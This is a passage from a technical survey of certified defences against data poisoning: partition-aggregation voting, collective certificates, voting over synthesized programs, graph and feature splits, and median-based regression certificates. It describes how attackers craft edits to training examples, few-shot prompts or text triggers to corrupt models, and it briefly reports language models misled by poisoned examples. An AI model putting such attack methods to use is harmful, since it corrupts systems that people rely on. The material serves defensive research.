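Certified accuracy assumes a separate attack on each input, each with the full budget, whereas a collective certificate covers a whole set of inputs under one attack. In an example by Chen and colleagues, three models vote on three photographs, and each model misclassifies a different one. An attacker who controls one model can overturn any prediction that model got right, so none of the three predictions has a certificate of 1. But the photograph it already misclassified keeps its two correct votes, so at least one prediction is safe, although nobody can tell in advance which one.

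To find the worst attack, the defender solves an integer program. Let A_g be 1 if the attack reaches model g and 0 otherwise. With a DPA split, the program chooses these values to overturn as many correct predictions as possible, under the condition that

Σ A_g ≤ insertions + deletions + 2 × alterations

The program assumes that the attacker can choose the vote of every model whose training data they alter. The collective certified accuracy comes from the predictions that the attacker cannot overturn and those that were never at risk.

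The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large cases. The defender can leave out every prediction whose certificate already covers the attack, then divide the remaining inputs into batches and solve each one separately. Adding the results gives a valid but cautious bound, because it allows a different attack on each batch. A batch size of one gives the usual certified accuracy.

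Larger batches give better bounds if the solver can finish. When Chen and colleagues allowed two seconds per image, the solver often ran out of time on the whole test set and returned a loose bound, so splitting the set into batches gave better results. They tried batch sizes from 50 to 300, and the best size increased with the attack size. For the two datasets with two classes, the solver found an exact solution within about 100 seconds.

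| Dataset | Models | Attack size | Separate certificates | Collective certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 20 | 1 | 77.88% | 78.31% |
| Electricity market | 20 | 5 | 73.62% | 74.58% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 82.46% | 83.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.64% | 61.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 47.05% | 51.13% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain at attack size 10 is about the same as the gain from Finite Aggregation with 32 times as many models. The collective certificate needs no extra training, but it does not guarantee any particular prediction. It suits a company that labels a million photographs and only needs to know how many labels one attack could change.

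The gains from Finite Aggregation and collective certificates partly overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses* computed collective certificates for both DPA and Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, but only at attack size 1, because its method has to check every possible set of poisoned buckets. The collective certificate raised certified accuracy by 0.94 points for DPA, but by only 0.42 points for Finite Aggregation with d = 32.

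Later papers extend the idea of one shared attack to other learners. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) calculates, without an ensemble, how many of a network's predictions one set of false labels can change. For models that learn from a handful of examples, *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* looks for the split of poisoned examples among the classes that causes the most errors over the whole test set. Ghitu and Wicker prove a collective certificate for DPA and extend it to generated text by treating each position in a sentence as a separate input, so one poisoned training set must account for every changed word.

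### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how many models the defender can train, what the attacker can change, and whether a small chance of a false certificate is acceptable.

| Method | Most useful when | Models to train | Chance of a false certificate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA with run-off | The budget is small, there are more than two classes, and attacks may be large | k | None | Slightly lower clean accuracy; a few certificates shrink |
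| Finite Aggregation | The budget is large and the expected attacks are small or medium-sized | k × d | None | d times the computation, in training and prediction |
| Several seeds per partition, with run-off | The budget is large and attacks may be large too | k × number of seeds | None | Gains vary widely between datasets |
| Certified bagging | The attacker alters existing examples, or the defender cannot make training repeatable | About 1,000 | Small, but grows with the number of inputs | Weak certificates with few models |
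| Collective certificate for DPA | The defender needs a guarantee for a known batch of inputs | k | None | Solver time; does not identify the safe predictions |

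## Voting over programs and other discrete hypotheses

DPA keeps all its models and has them vote on each new input. This doesn't suit a user who wants a single result to read and reuse, such as a short program. A defender can still use partition aggregation, but the vote must choose one program, and each group may contain only one or two examples.

### Programming by example

In programming by example, a user gives a few inputs with the outputs they want, and software called a synthesizer looks for a program that produces those outputs. For example, someone types "Ada" next to "Ada Lovelace" in a spreadsheet, and the software fills in first names for the rest of the column. The synthesizer searches a hypothesis space, here all the programs up to some length in a small language. The programs that fit all the examples form the version space.

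Raza and Gulwani (2018) point out in *Disjunctive Program Synthesis* that many programs can fit a few examples, so the synthesizer has to rank them. A common rule is to return the simplest program that fits. If no program fits every example, the synthesizer can return the one with the fewest mistakes and break ties by simplicity.

Suppose a user wants the first word of each name and gives five examples.

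| Name | Wanted output | "First word" gives | "All but the last word" gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | Ada | Ada | Ada |
| Alan Turing | Alan | Alan | Alan |
| Grace Hopper | Grace | Grace | Grace |
| Kurt Gödel | Kurt | Kurt | Kurt |
| Mary Ann Evans | Mary | Mary | Mary Ann |

Only the last example separates the two programs. If an attacker changes "Mary" to "Mary Ann", "all but the last word" fits all five examples and "first word" fails on one, so the synthesizer returns the wrong program. An ordinary typo such as "Mari" does no harm, because both programs fail on one example and the synthesizer returns the simpler one, "first word".

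Si and Zhang compared deliberate edits with accidental ones on eight hand-built tasks. In every task, one well-chosen change to an output broke the program. They also tested random changes, with 200 trials per task. Typos broke the program in 10.3% of trials, random outputs from the attacker's own pool in 11.0%, and random outputs matched to the size of the attacker's edit in 16.7%.

### Voting by behaviour

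Si and Zhang's defence, version-space partition aggregation (VPA), has four steps.

1. Divide the examples into disjoint groups.
2. Run the synthesizer separately on each group.
3. Run each resulting program on the same fixed set of test inputs. The list of its outputs is its semantic signature.
4. Put programs with the same signature into one cluster, and return the simplest program in the largest cluster.

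Counting votes by comparing the text of the programs would not work, because different programs can do the same thing. "First word" and "text before the first space" give the same output for every name that contains a space. If one group of examples includes "Plato", which has no space, the synthesizer has to return "first word" for that group, but it might return "text before the first space" for the others. Comparing text would count these as votes for different answers.

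With the test inputs "Emmy Noether" and "John Stuart Mill", both of those programs have the signature (Emmy, John), while "all but the last word" has (Emmy, John Stuart).

Code generators use signatures in the same way to choose among several programs that a language model wrote for one task. *Semantic Voting* (2026) runs each program with a five-second limit, rounds decimals to six places, and treats a crash or a timeout as another kind of output. The vote protects against unlucky guesses, but not against poison in the language model's training data, because all the programs come from the same model.

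Signatures can also be too strict. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) warns that valid programs may split the vote by differing on a single unusual input. If "Plato" were one of the test inputs, "first word" and "text before the first space" would fall into different clusters. The paper's method selects the program whose outputs agree most with those of all the others. VPA's certificate doesn't apply to that rule, because an attacker could introduce a compromise program that partly agrees with many of the others.

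### What the vote certifies

If v₁ groups support the largest cluster and v₂ support the second largest, the certificate is

ρ = ⌊ (v₁ − v₂ − 1) / 2 ⌋

This is DPA's general theorem with ties counted against the defender. If all three groups agree, the certificate is (3 − 0 − 1)/2 = 1. A 2–1 vote has a certificate of 0, because editing one example in either winning group may overturn it.

The certificate counts edited examples, and it depends on three conditions.

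**Each edit must affect only one group.** Si and Zhang's attacker mostly changes the outputs of a fixed list of examples. As with label flips in DPA, the defender can therefore assign examples to groups by input or position, but not by output.

The language, including any pieces of text the programs can use, must be fixed before the split to avoid a leak through a shared vocabulary.

The test inputs must distinguish between the programs, because the certificate guarantees only the signature. If all the test inputs were two-word names, "first word" and "all but the last word" would have the same signature, and an attack could change which of them VPA returns without changing the winning cluster. The test inputs must also come from a source the attacker can't edit. A natural choice is the rest of the user's column, because the certificate then covers the outputs the user will see.

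Here is VPA at work on the five names, with "Mary" changed to "Mary Ann".

| Group | Examples | Program before the attack | Program after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing | first word | first word |
| 2 | Grace Hopper, Kurt Gödel | first word | first word |
| 3 | Mary Ann Evans | first word | all but the last word |

The vote goes from 3–0 to 2–1, so VPA still returns "first word". The certificate before the attack is 1, which covers this edit. A defender who has only the edited examples would compute a certificate of 0 from the 2–1 vote.

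A user who doesn't need a single program can let the groups vote on each output separately, which is ordinary DPA with programs as base models. After the attack, all three programs return "Emmy" for "Emmy Noether", so that output has a certificate of 1. Only the outputs for names with three or more words have a certificate of 0.

### When no solver can be right

Si and Zhang define the disagreement margin as the number of examples on which the target program and a rival give different outputs. In the example with names, it is 1. If two possible targets differ on at most 2k examples and the attacker can edit k outputs, no solver can be right in both cases. They prove this by constructing one set of examples that could have come from either target.

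1. Let p and q be the two programs. Divide the examples on which they differ into two sets, A and B, with at most k examples in each.
2. Give the examples in A the outputs of p, and those in B the outputs of q. On all the other examples, p and q agree.
3. If p is the target, the attacker can produce this data by editing only B. If q is the target, the attacker can produce it by editing only A.
4. The solver sees the same data in both cases and returns the same program, which is wrong in at least one of them.

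The edited list of names is an example of this with k = 1. It could come from a user who wants first words, with one edit by an attacker, or from a user who wants everything but the last word, with no attacker.

The ordinary synthesizer already reaches this limit. If every rival differs from the target on at least 2k + 1 examples, then after k edits the target makes at most k mistakes and every rival makes at least k + 1. Choosing the program with the fewest mistakes therefore recovers the target, and voting cannot extend this guarantee to smaller margins.

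When the vote recovers a target with a small margin, it does so because it is biased towards simple programs. In the example with names, groups 1 and 2 do not contain the decisive example, so they return the simpler program by default. If the user had wanted everything but the last word, VPA would have returned "first word" even without an attack.

A defender who can list all the programs can also get a certificate without splitting the examples. This certificate can be derived from the same counting argument. One edit changes the number of mistakes any program makes by at most one, so it narrows the gap between two programs by at most two. If the best program makes no mistakes on 20 examples and the next-best program that behaves differently makes nine, the result withstands (9 − 0 − 1)/2 = 4 edits. A vote of five groups can certify at most two edits. Partition aggregation is more useful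 when the defender can't list the hypotheses, as with neural networks.

### Tasks built to have a small margin

Si and Zhang generated sets of 30 tasks, each with a target and a rival that differ on a chosen number of examples. The table shows accuracy after the attack.

| Examples | Disagreement margin | Edits | Without the vote | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
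| 7 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the best result for VPA, and it held even when the attacker searched for the edit that would most damage the vote. On the same tasks, typos never broke the unsplit synthesizer, and random edits of matched size broke it in 6.5% of trials.

In the last row, the attacker knew the groups. When Si and Zhang hid the groups from the attacker and averaged over eight random groupings, accuracy was 12.5%, exactly one in eight. This is consistent with only one grouping having put both edited examples in the same group by chance, leaving the other two groups untouched.

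The recovery in the first row depends on which program the solver prefers. In a separate test, Si and Zhang changed the ranking to favour either the target or the rival. VPA and trimmed loss, a simpler method that ignores the worst-fitting examples, both scored 100% when the ranking favoured the target and 0% when it favoured the rival. This agrees with the ambiguity proof, which rules out succeeding in both cases.

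Si and Zhang also gave 20 margin-1 tasks to language models as prompts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every clean prompt correctly and every attacked prompt incorrectly. But the edited examples in a margin-1 task fit the rival perfectly, so a model that follows the examples has to give the wrong answer.

A greedy search, which picks the most damaging edit at each step, found none of the two-edit attacks on tasks with a margin of 2 or 3. An exhaustive search of the same candidates found an attack on every task. The first edit in a two-edit attack often does nothing by itself, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing it.

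### Tasks from public collections

Si and Zhang used string tasks from SyGuS, a competition for program synthesizers. Each task had three or five training examples and one held-out example.

| Training examples | Attack | Tasks broken without the vote | Accuracy with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 output changed | 1 of 79 | 98.7% |
| 3 | 2 outputs changed | 79 of 79 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 inputs changed | 21 of 79 | – |
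| 3 | 3 inputs changed | 69 of 79 | 12.7% |
| 3 | 2 examples deleted | 1 of 79 | – |
| 3 | 2 false examples added | 1 of 79 | – |
| 5 | 2 outputs changed | 0 of 66 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 outputs changed | 66 of 66 | 0% |

Voting did not change accuracy in any row that reports a figure for it. All tasks failed in two rows, which was almost inevitable because an attacker who can edit two of three outputs, or three of five, controls a majority of the examples. Even a rival that differs from the target on every example then gives a margin of at most 2k, so the ambiguity proof applies whenever the list contains a suitable rival.

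The 66 tasks that survived two edits are weaker evidence than they look, because the search considered only two replacement outputs per example, which allows 40 different pairs of edits. The number of candidates also mattered in the first row, where a search with 100 candidates found the one successful attack that a search with 20 had missed.

That attack succeeded on the task of removing a country name from the end of a text. One edit made the synthesizer return the program "first word" instead, which gave the right answer on only a third of 18 further inputs. Si and Zhang had added the country operation to the language to handle this kind of task. Extending the language lets the synthesizer solve more tasks but can also give an attacker more ways to corrupt the result, so the defender has to test robustness again after each extension.

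Voting over overlapping subsets did much worse. With one output changed, accuracy was 12.7% for voting over subsets that each leave out one example, and 13.9% for voting over random subsets. Si and Zhang attribute this to having too few examples. Overlap is probably part of the reason too. With three examples, each one is in two of the three leave-one-out subsets, so a single edit can affect a majority of the votes.

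### Were the clean votes really close?

Si and Zhang attribute VPA's failure on SyGuS to its narrow vote margins. They report an average margin of 1.03 votes and an average certificate of 0.01 over the 79 tasks with three examples. With three groups, these averages are possible only if the vote was 2–1 on 78 tasks and 3–0 on one.

These votes almost certainly come from the attacked data. An attacker who edits two of three single-example groups typically produces a 2–1 vote for the wrong program. The clean votes must have had much wider margins, because deleting two of the three examples broke only one task. If the search tried every pair of deletions, any one example was enough to find a working program for the other 78 tasks. Three clean single-example groups would then agree, giving a margin of three votes and a certificate of 1.

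The attack would therefore have caused the narrow margins, rather than succeeding because of them. VPA failed because three groups cannot certify a program against two edits. More groups would help, but each group needs at least one example, and these tasks had only three examples.

The same question applies to the generated margin-1 tasks, where Si and Zhang report a margin of one vote and a certificate of 0. They therefore describe the 100% recovery as an experimental result, not a certified one. If they counted those votes after the attack too, the clean votes may have been unanimous, as in the example with names, in which case the clean certificate would have covered the single edit.

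### What splitting costs when attacks fail

On 30 randomly generated tasks with five examples each, the attacker found no edit that harmed the unsplit synthesizer, which stayed at 100% accuracy. In the one run for which Si and Zhang give a figure, VPA's accuracy was 97.5%, so splitting lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points with no benefit.

Playgol, another collection of string tasks, shows a similar pattern. Without the vote, the attack lowered accuracy on 8 of 141 tasks, leaving 133 unharmed. With the vote, VPA recovered the target's signature on 129. These counts measure different things, since a program can miss the exact signature and still get the held-out examples right. Average accuracy is a fairer comparison. VPA's was 92.2%, and the unsplit synthesizer's must have been at least 94.3% if all 141 tasks started at full accuracy. The difference amounts to about three tasks, too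 few to show that the vote does harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

These figures cover only tasks that the language could solve. Si and Zhang excluded 184 of Playgol's 325 tasks. For 180, the synthesizer found no program that fitted the examples, and for the other four it found one that failed on the held-out examples. They also chose 30 further SyGuS tasks after fixing the language, which could solve only six of them. Two edits broke all six, with or without the vote.

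### How many examples a group needs

A synthesizer with too few examples can return a program that fits them by accident. *SynGuar* (2021) shows how to calculate the number of examples a synthesizer needs from the size of the hypothesis space. Si and Zhang's language has 379,910 programs. By the standard worst-case formula for a space of this size, a program that fits about 160 random examples has an error below 10% with 95% confidence. Three groups would need about 480 examples in total. Preferring simple programs can greatly reduce this number, as the SyGuS results show, but only when the target is simple. The general bound for voting over finite hypothesis spaces is even more demanding. For this language, it gives a guarantee only if fewer than about one example in 580 is corrupt.

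Experiments with decision trees show how the loss of accuracy depends on subset size. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of simple tests, such as whether an email contains a certain word. In the 1990s, Chan and Stolfo's *A Comparative Evaluation of Voting and Meta-learning on Partitioned Data* split datasets into 2 to 64 disjoint subsets because the full datasets were too large for a computer's memory. On a DNA task with 3,190 examples, a single tree was right more than 90% of the time. With 64 subsets of about 45 examples, plain voting lost well over 10% of that accuracy. On another DNA task with 20,000 examples, accuracy mostly fell with two subsets and then recovered as the number of subsets grew.

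Chan and Stolfo lost less accuracy on the first task when they trained another model to combine the trees' predictions. Using this model would invalidate a poisoning certificate, because they trained it on examples from all the subsets, and one bad example could change how it combines the predictions for every input.

The loss seems to come from the size of the subsets rather than from keeping them disjoint. Chawla (2003) found that trees and neural networks trained on disjoint subsets did at least as well as those trained by bagging with samples of the same size.

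In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) applied partition aggregation to random forests, which are themselves ensembles of trees. They flipped randomly chosen labels and compared one forest trained on all the data with 21 forests trained on separate parts.

| Dataset | Training examples | Clean accuracy, 1 forest / 21 forests | Accuracy with 25% of labels flipped, 1 forest / 21 forests |
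|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules | 1,628 | 91.9% / 88.2% | 80.5% / 85.5% |
| Android malware | 11,607 | 98.8% / 97.1% | 87.7% / 96.9% |
| Spam | 2,901 | 94.9% / 90.1% | 86.8% / 91.3% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 864 | 69.9% / 67.6% | 60.6% / 64.0% |

Splitting lowers accuracy by two to five percentage points on clean data and raises it by three to nine under attack. But 21 forests can certify a prediction against at most 10 flipped labels, far fewer than the 2,900 or so that make up a quarter of the malware labels. The gains were also measured with random flips, and an attacker who chose the labels carefully could do more damage.

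Anisetti and colleagues hash the examples by their features, then assign them to the forests in turn so that each forest gets an equal share. Like other splits by position, this one can support a certificate against flipped labels but not against inserted examples.

### Getting one readable model

People often choose decision trees and logical rules because they can read them, but a large ensemble loses that advantage. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) ran DPA with 1,000 trees and obtained strong guarantees, but nobody can check a decision by reading that many trees.

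VPA avoids this by returning a single program, but voting on whole programs works only if different groups produce programs with the same behaviour. Two trees trained on different data will usually differ on at least a few inputs, so nearly every tree could end up in its own cluster. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) uses a similar vote to protect privacy, and explicitly requires a form of this condition: its learner must have a reasonable chance of returning the same hypothesis from independent samples. The method runs the learner on many samples, keeps the hypotheses that recur, and uses fresh examples to choose an accurate one.

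Vos and colleagues' own method trains one tree and adds randomness to limit how much any single example can affect the result. The parameter ε sets this limit. If the attacker adds or removes x examples, the expected accuracy is at least e^(−εx) times the clean accuracy. With ε = 0.01 and 100 poisoned examples, this lower bound is about 37% of the clean accuracy.

The randomness reduces accuracy. When telling handwritten zeros from ones, an ordinary tree reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for a private tree with ε = 0.1 and 77.7% with ε = 0.01. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, not individual predictions. In practice, the private trees resisted a backdoor attack well. Poisoning about one of the 11,200 training images (0.01%) made the ordinary tree misclassify almost every zero with the trigger. With up to 1% poison, the private trees misclassified fewer than 20% of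 these zeros on average.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) certifies predictions of a single ordinary tree by reasoning about all the trees that training could produce from slightly different data. This method needs no vote and keeps the tree readable, but Vos and colleagues report that for trees of depth 4, four poisoned examples often reduce the guaranteed accuracy to zero.

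Voting is also common in inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Liu and Cropper (2025), in *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, cite earlier work in which bagging raised accuracy by 3–4%. Their own method runs the learner once and combines the rules it finds along the way, which improves accuracy by 4% with less than 1% more computation. This method would not defend against poisoning, because all the rules come from the same examples and one bad example could affect every vote.

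### Certifying that an answer is correct

With a known hypothesis space, a defender can certify that an answer is correct, whereas DPA certifies only that it is stable. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that guarantees a correct prediction as long as the target is in the hypothesis space and the attacker corrupted no more than a stated share of the examples.

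The method relies on agreement instead of voting. If the attacker changed at most k examples, the target makes at most k mistakes on the data, so the learner considers every hypothesis with at most k mistakes. If they all give the same answer for an input, that answer must be correct.

Balcan and colleagues study yes-or-no predictions, but the argument also works for programs. Take the edited list of names with k = 1, and suppose the language contains only "first word", "last word" and "all but the last word". "Last word" is wrong on all five examples, so the learner rules it out. The other two programs both give "Emmy" for "Emmy Noether", so that answer must be correct. They disagree on "John Stuart Mill", so the learner gives no guarantee for that name.

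Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can offer this kind of guarantee on a substantially larger set of inputs. The reason is much the same as in Si and Zhang's proof, which is that where two plausible targets disagree, a learner can't tell from the data which is right.

The method uses all the examples together, so it avoids the drawbacks of splitting them. Its main weakness is that it assumes the target is in the hypothesis space. On Playgol, it was usually easy to notice when the target program was missing, because no program fitted the examples. The four tasks where a program fitted the training examples but failed on the held-out ones are more worrying, because a user would have seen no warning.

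*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) adds a preference for simple hypotheses to this approach. For each answer, the learner also reports how complex the target would have to be for a different answer to be possible. In the example with names, it could give "John" for "John Stuart Mill" and guarantee that this is correct if at most one example is corrupt and the target is simpler than "all but the last word". VPA also assumes that the target is simple, but its output doesn't include this condition.

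## Adapting the method to graphs, features and numerical predictions

DPA splits the training set by whole examples and counts the base models' votes for each class. Splitting by example doesn't suit a citation network, where an attacker may forge a single link, and voting doesn't suit house price prediction, where base models will rarely predict exactly the same price. In such cases the defender can change what to split and how to combine the outputs, and most of the proof still applies.

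### Data whose parts depend on one another

Statisticians usually assume that training examples are independent of one another. In a network of papers that cite each other, they plainly aren't. But DPA's proof never uses that assumption, and Gosch and colleagues restate it for data of any structure. They separate the data into trusted objects, which every base model receives in full, and objects that may be poisoned, which the defender divides by hash. With d again standing for the largest number of partitions that one poisoned object can affect, and r for the attack size, the prediction cannot change if

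d × r ≤ ρ(x)

where ρ(x) is DPA's certificate, computed from the votes as before. The reason is that r changes alter at most d × r partitions, and so at most d × r votes.

When each object goes into one partition, d is 1, but it can be higher when the defender splits two kinds of data at once. Suppose there are enough links for 100 partitions but only enough labels for 50, so each group of labels goes to two base models. A false label can then change two votes, while a false link can change only one. If ρ(x) is 12, the prediction withstands six false labels or twelve false links.

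Gosch and colleagues assign each link to a partition by hashing the features of the two papers it joins (essentially the words they contain). They hash the features in both orders and add the results, so the link lands in the same partition whichever paper comes first. Each base model must also use only the links in its own partition when it makes predictions. If every model used the full graph to predict, one false link next to the paper being classified could change every vote.

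### Too few labels and links to share out

A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. The Cora-ML dataset has 2,810 papers on seven topics, with about 8,000 links between them. An ordinary graph neural network reaches 78.77% accuracy on it without splitting. When the labels are divided among 80 base models, accuracy falls to about 40%, because each model has only about ten labels. Even if 40% of the papers have labels, splitting them into 281 partitions leaves about four labels in each, so every model lacks examples of at least three topics.

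Links become scarce just as quickly. With fifty partitions, each has about 160 links, so at most 320 of the 2,810 papers can have a neighbour in any one partition.

A network that uses only the words of each paper ignores links, so no number of false links can affect it. A certificate against false links is therefore worth having only where certified accuracy exceeds the accuracy of this words-only network. On Cora-ML, the words-only network reaches 74.02%, less than five points below the unsplit graph network. It is more accurate than the graph network on CiteSeer, another citation dataset (70.35% against 67.46%), but much less accurate on Cora, a close relative of Cora-ML (67.78% against 76.18%), and on PubMed (73.09% against 83.66%). Gosch and colleagues found that PGNNCert, an earlier method for splitting graphs, had lower certified accuracy than the words-only network's accuracy on every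 dataset they tried.

### Filling the gaps inside each partition

Their own remedy is self-training, in which a model's guesses become extra training data. For labels, it begins with label propagation, which relies on the tendency of papers to cite others on the same topic. Each paper has a score for each topic, and the program repeatedly updates the scores:

S ← α Ã S + (1 − α) Y

Here S is the table of scores, Y holds the known labels, and Ã describes the links, scaled down for papers with many. Gosch and colleagues set α to 0.9, so most of a paper's score comes from its neighbours. Once the scores stop changing, the program turns the 50 highest-scoring papers for each topic into pseudo-labels. It then trains a graph network on the enlarged set, adds that network's 50 most confident predictions per topic, and trains the final base model. On Cora-ML, this can expand ten true labels into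 a set of several hundred. Propagation works best as the first step because it needs no trained network, and ten labels are too few to train a good one.

The pseudo-labels do not weaken the certificate if only labels can be poisoned. Each pseudo-label depends only on the words and links, which are trusted, and on the labels in its own partition. One false label may produce dozens of false pseudo-labels, but they all go into the same base model, which still has one vote. Pooling pseudo-labels across partitions would break the guarantee, because one false label could then affect several votes.

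For links, the program first trains a network on the few real links in each partition. It then joins pairs of papers that this network confidently assigns to the same topic, adding up to 20 times as many links as the original graph contains. Finally, it trains a second network on the result.

Clean accuracy rose to around 80% with the labels split, 76% with the links split and 67% with both split, and the pattern was similar for three kinds of graph network. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 66.5% with 5% of the labels flipped and 36.2% with 10% flipped. LabelCert, an exact method that can handle at most 100 to 200 labels, reached 68.7% and 32.6%. The ensemble's certified accuracy at 5% varied by almost 18 points between runs, so the comparison at that level is weak evidence. The ensemble also works on graphs far too large for LabelCert.

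The results for links deserve more scepticism. With 800 partitions, a Cora-ML base model has about ten real links and perhaps tens of thousands of invented ones, so nearly all of its graph comes from the words and labels. Running the same procedure with no real links would be a fairer baseline than the plain words-only network. If that did equally well, the defender could discard the citations and withstand any number of false links.

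Splitting both labels and links is harder still. On the smaller datasets, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten partitions, and hardly any predictions withstood even one poisoned label or link. Self-training also depends on links mostly joining nodes of the same class. In artificial graphs, it began to help when 60% of links did so and worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% do.

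### Splitting columns instead of rows

Some attackers can alter every example, but only part of each one. For example, if each column of a table comes from a different sensor, someone who controls one sensor can falsify a value in every row, including the row the model is about to classify. DPA offers no protection here, because every partition contains poisoned rows.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) introduces Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA), which splits the table by columns instead of rows. Each base model trains on all the rows but uses only its own columns, both in training and when it classifies a new input. A corrupted column therefore affects only one vote, whether the attacker changes it in the training data, the new input or both. The certificate uses DPA's formula but counts columns. For example, suppose each column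 is a sensor and the certificate is 3. If an attacker falsifies sensors 2 and 5 in the training data and sensors 5 and 9 in the input, the prediction is safe because only three sensors are involved.

The split also reverses some of DPA's weaknesses. Rescaling a column by its average over the whole training set is safe in FPA, because the average depends only on that column. Two precautions follow from the proof. Rescaling each row by its own total is unsafe, because one false value would change the others. A defender who turns a category such as "neighbourhood" into several yes-or-no columns should keep those columns together, or one false entry could affect several models.

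FPA no longer protects against inserted examples, because each one changes every column. The basic guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct, since all the models share them.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with an improved version of randomised ablation, the method that inspired DPA. Ablation covers only changes to the input. Two of the four datasets contained images, with each pixel as a feature. The other two required numerical predictions. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature for Weather, or within 15% of the true house price for Ames.

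| Dataset | Features | Median certificate, FPA / ablation | Clean accuracy, FPA / ablation | FPA's accuracy at ablation's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 / 10 | 62.4% / 64.7% | 75.0% |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 / 10 | 87.2% / 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 / 1 | 76.1% / 75.2% | 85.3% |
| Ames | 352 | 3 / 1 | 65.5% / 67.2% | 84.6% |

FPA is more accurate than ablation on all four datasets when both have the same median certificate. The image results rely on the run-off election described earlier. With a plain vote, the median certificate is 11 for CIFAR-10 and 9 for MNIST, and the MNIST median is lower than ablation's.

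Larger certificates lower accuracy considerably, however. Going from 10 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 reduces it by 12.6 percentage points, and going from one feature to three on Ames reduces it by 19.1. The network that Levine and Feizi used for DPA reaches 92.80% on CIFAR-10 when it is given whole images, so a 13-pixel certificate reduces accuracy by roughly 30 points.

It is surprising that the loss isn't greater, since each of the 115 base models in the best CIFAR-10 ensemble uses only about nine of the 1,024 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each model's pixels evenly over the image, because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information. This raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points compared with choosing pixels at random.

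FPA is also much faster than ablation at prediction time. It takes about 7 milliseconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation, which has to classify up to 100,000 partly blanked copies. FPA's certificates also have no chance of error.

With 180 models, 41.0% of CIFAR-10 predictions withstand changes to 25 pixels, provided the attacker uses the same 25 positions in every image. Hammoudeh and Lowd equate this to 1.25 million altered pixels across 50,000 training images. That count is correct but makes the guarantee sound stronger than it is, because an attacker who alters different pixels in different images could soon affect every base model. The guarantee suits data from sensors, or data bought from several suppliers, better than it suits photographs.

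*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to text by hashing words. Every occurrence of a word, in training and in use, goes to the same group, so a one-word trigger can corrupt only one base model even if the attacker plants it in thousands of texts. The method also sorts the words within each group so that their order cannot serve as a trigger. As a result, no base model can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The paper uses three, five or seven groups, so the guarantee can cover at most one, two or three trigger words respectively. Here too, the guarantee does not cover false labels.

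### A median in place of a vote

Base models that predict numbers seldom give exactly the same answer, so counting identical answers is useless. Averaging is no better, because one corrupted model can move the average as far as the attacker likes. In their earlier work on regression, Hammoudeh and Lowd split the data as in DPA, use an odd number of models, T, and take the median of their predictions.

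The defender chooses a band of acceptable answers and certifies that the median will stay inside it. For the upper limit, the number of changes the prediction withstands is

(number of predictions at or below the limit) − ⌈T/2⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The lower limit works the same way, with predictions at or above it, and the certificate is the smaller of the two results.

Suppose seven models estimate the price of a house, in thousands of dollars, as

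182, 188, 199, 204, 209, 212, 218

The median is 204, and the defender accepts anything from 190 to 220. All seven predictions are at or below 220, so the median stays at or below 220 if at most 7 − 4 = 3 of them change. Only five are at or above 190, so the median stays at or above 190 if at most 5 − 4 = 1 changes. The certificate is the smaller of these two numbers, 1.

| Attack | Predictions in order | Median |
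|---|---|---|
| None | 182, 188, 199, 204, 209, 212, 218 | 204 |
| One model forced to 0 | 0, 182, 188, 199, 204, 209, 212 | 199 |
| Two models forced to 0 | 0, 0, 182, 188, 199, 204, 209 | 188, outside the band |

This is equivalent to a DPA vote between two classes. Five models predict a price of at least 190, two predict a lower price, and (5 − 2)/2 rounds down to 1. Methods for certifying two-class votes therefore also work for numerical predictions, including methods that let training subsets overlap.

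A defender with no particular band in mind can instead choose a number of changes, r, and find the band that the median must stay within. Its ends are the values r places below and r places above the original median. In this example, the band is 199 to 209 after one change, 188 to 212 after two, and 182 to 218 after three, while after four changes the median has no limit.

Hammoudeh and Lowd centred the band on the true value in their experiments, so a certified prediction was both accurate and stable. The certificates depend heavily on the width of the band, which was 15% of the price for houses and diamonds, 3°C for temperatures and three years for life expectancy. For Ames house prices and life expectancy, half of the predictions withstood changes to up to about 26 (1%) of the roughly 2,600 training examples.

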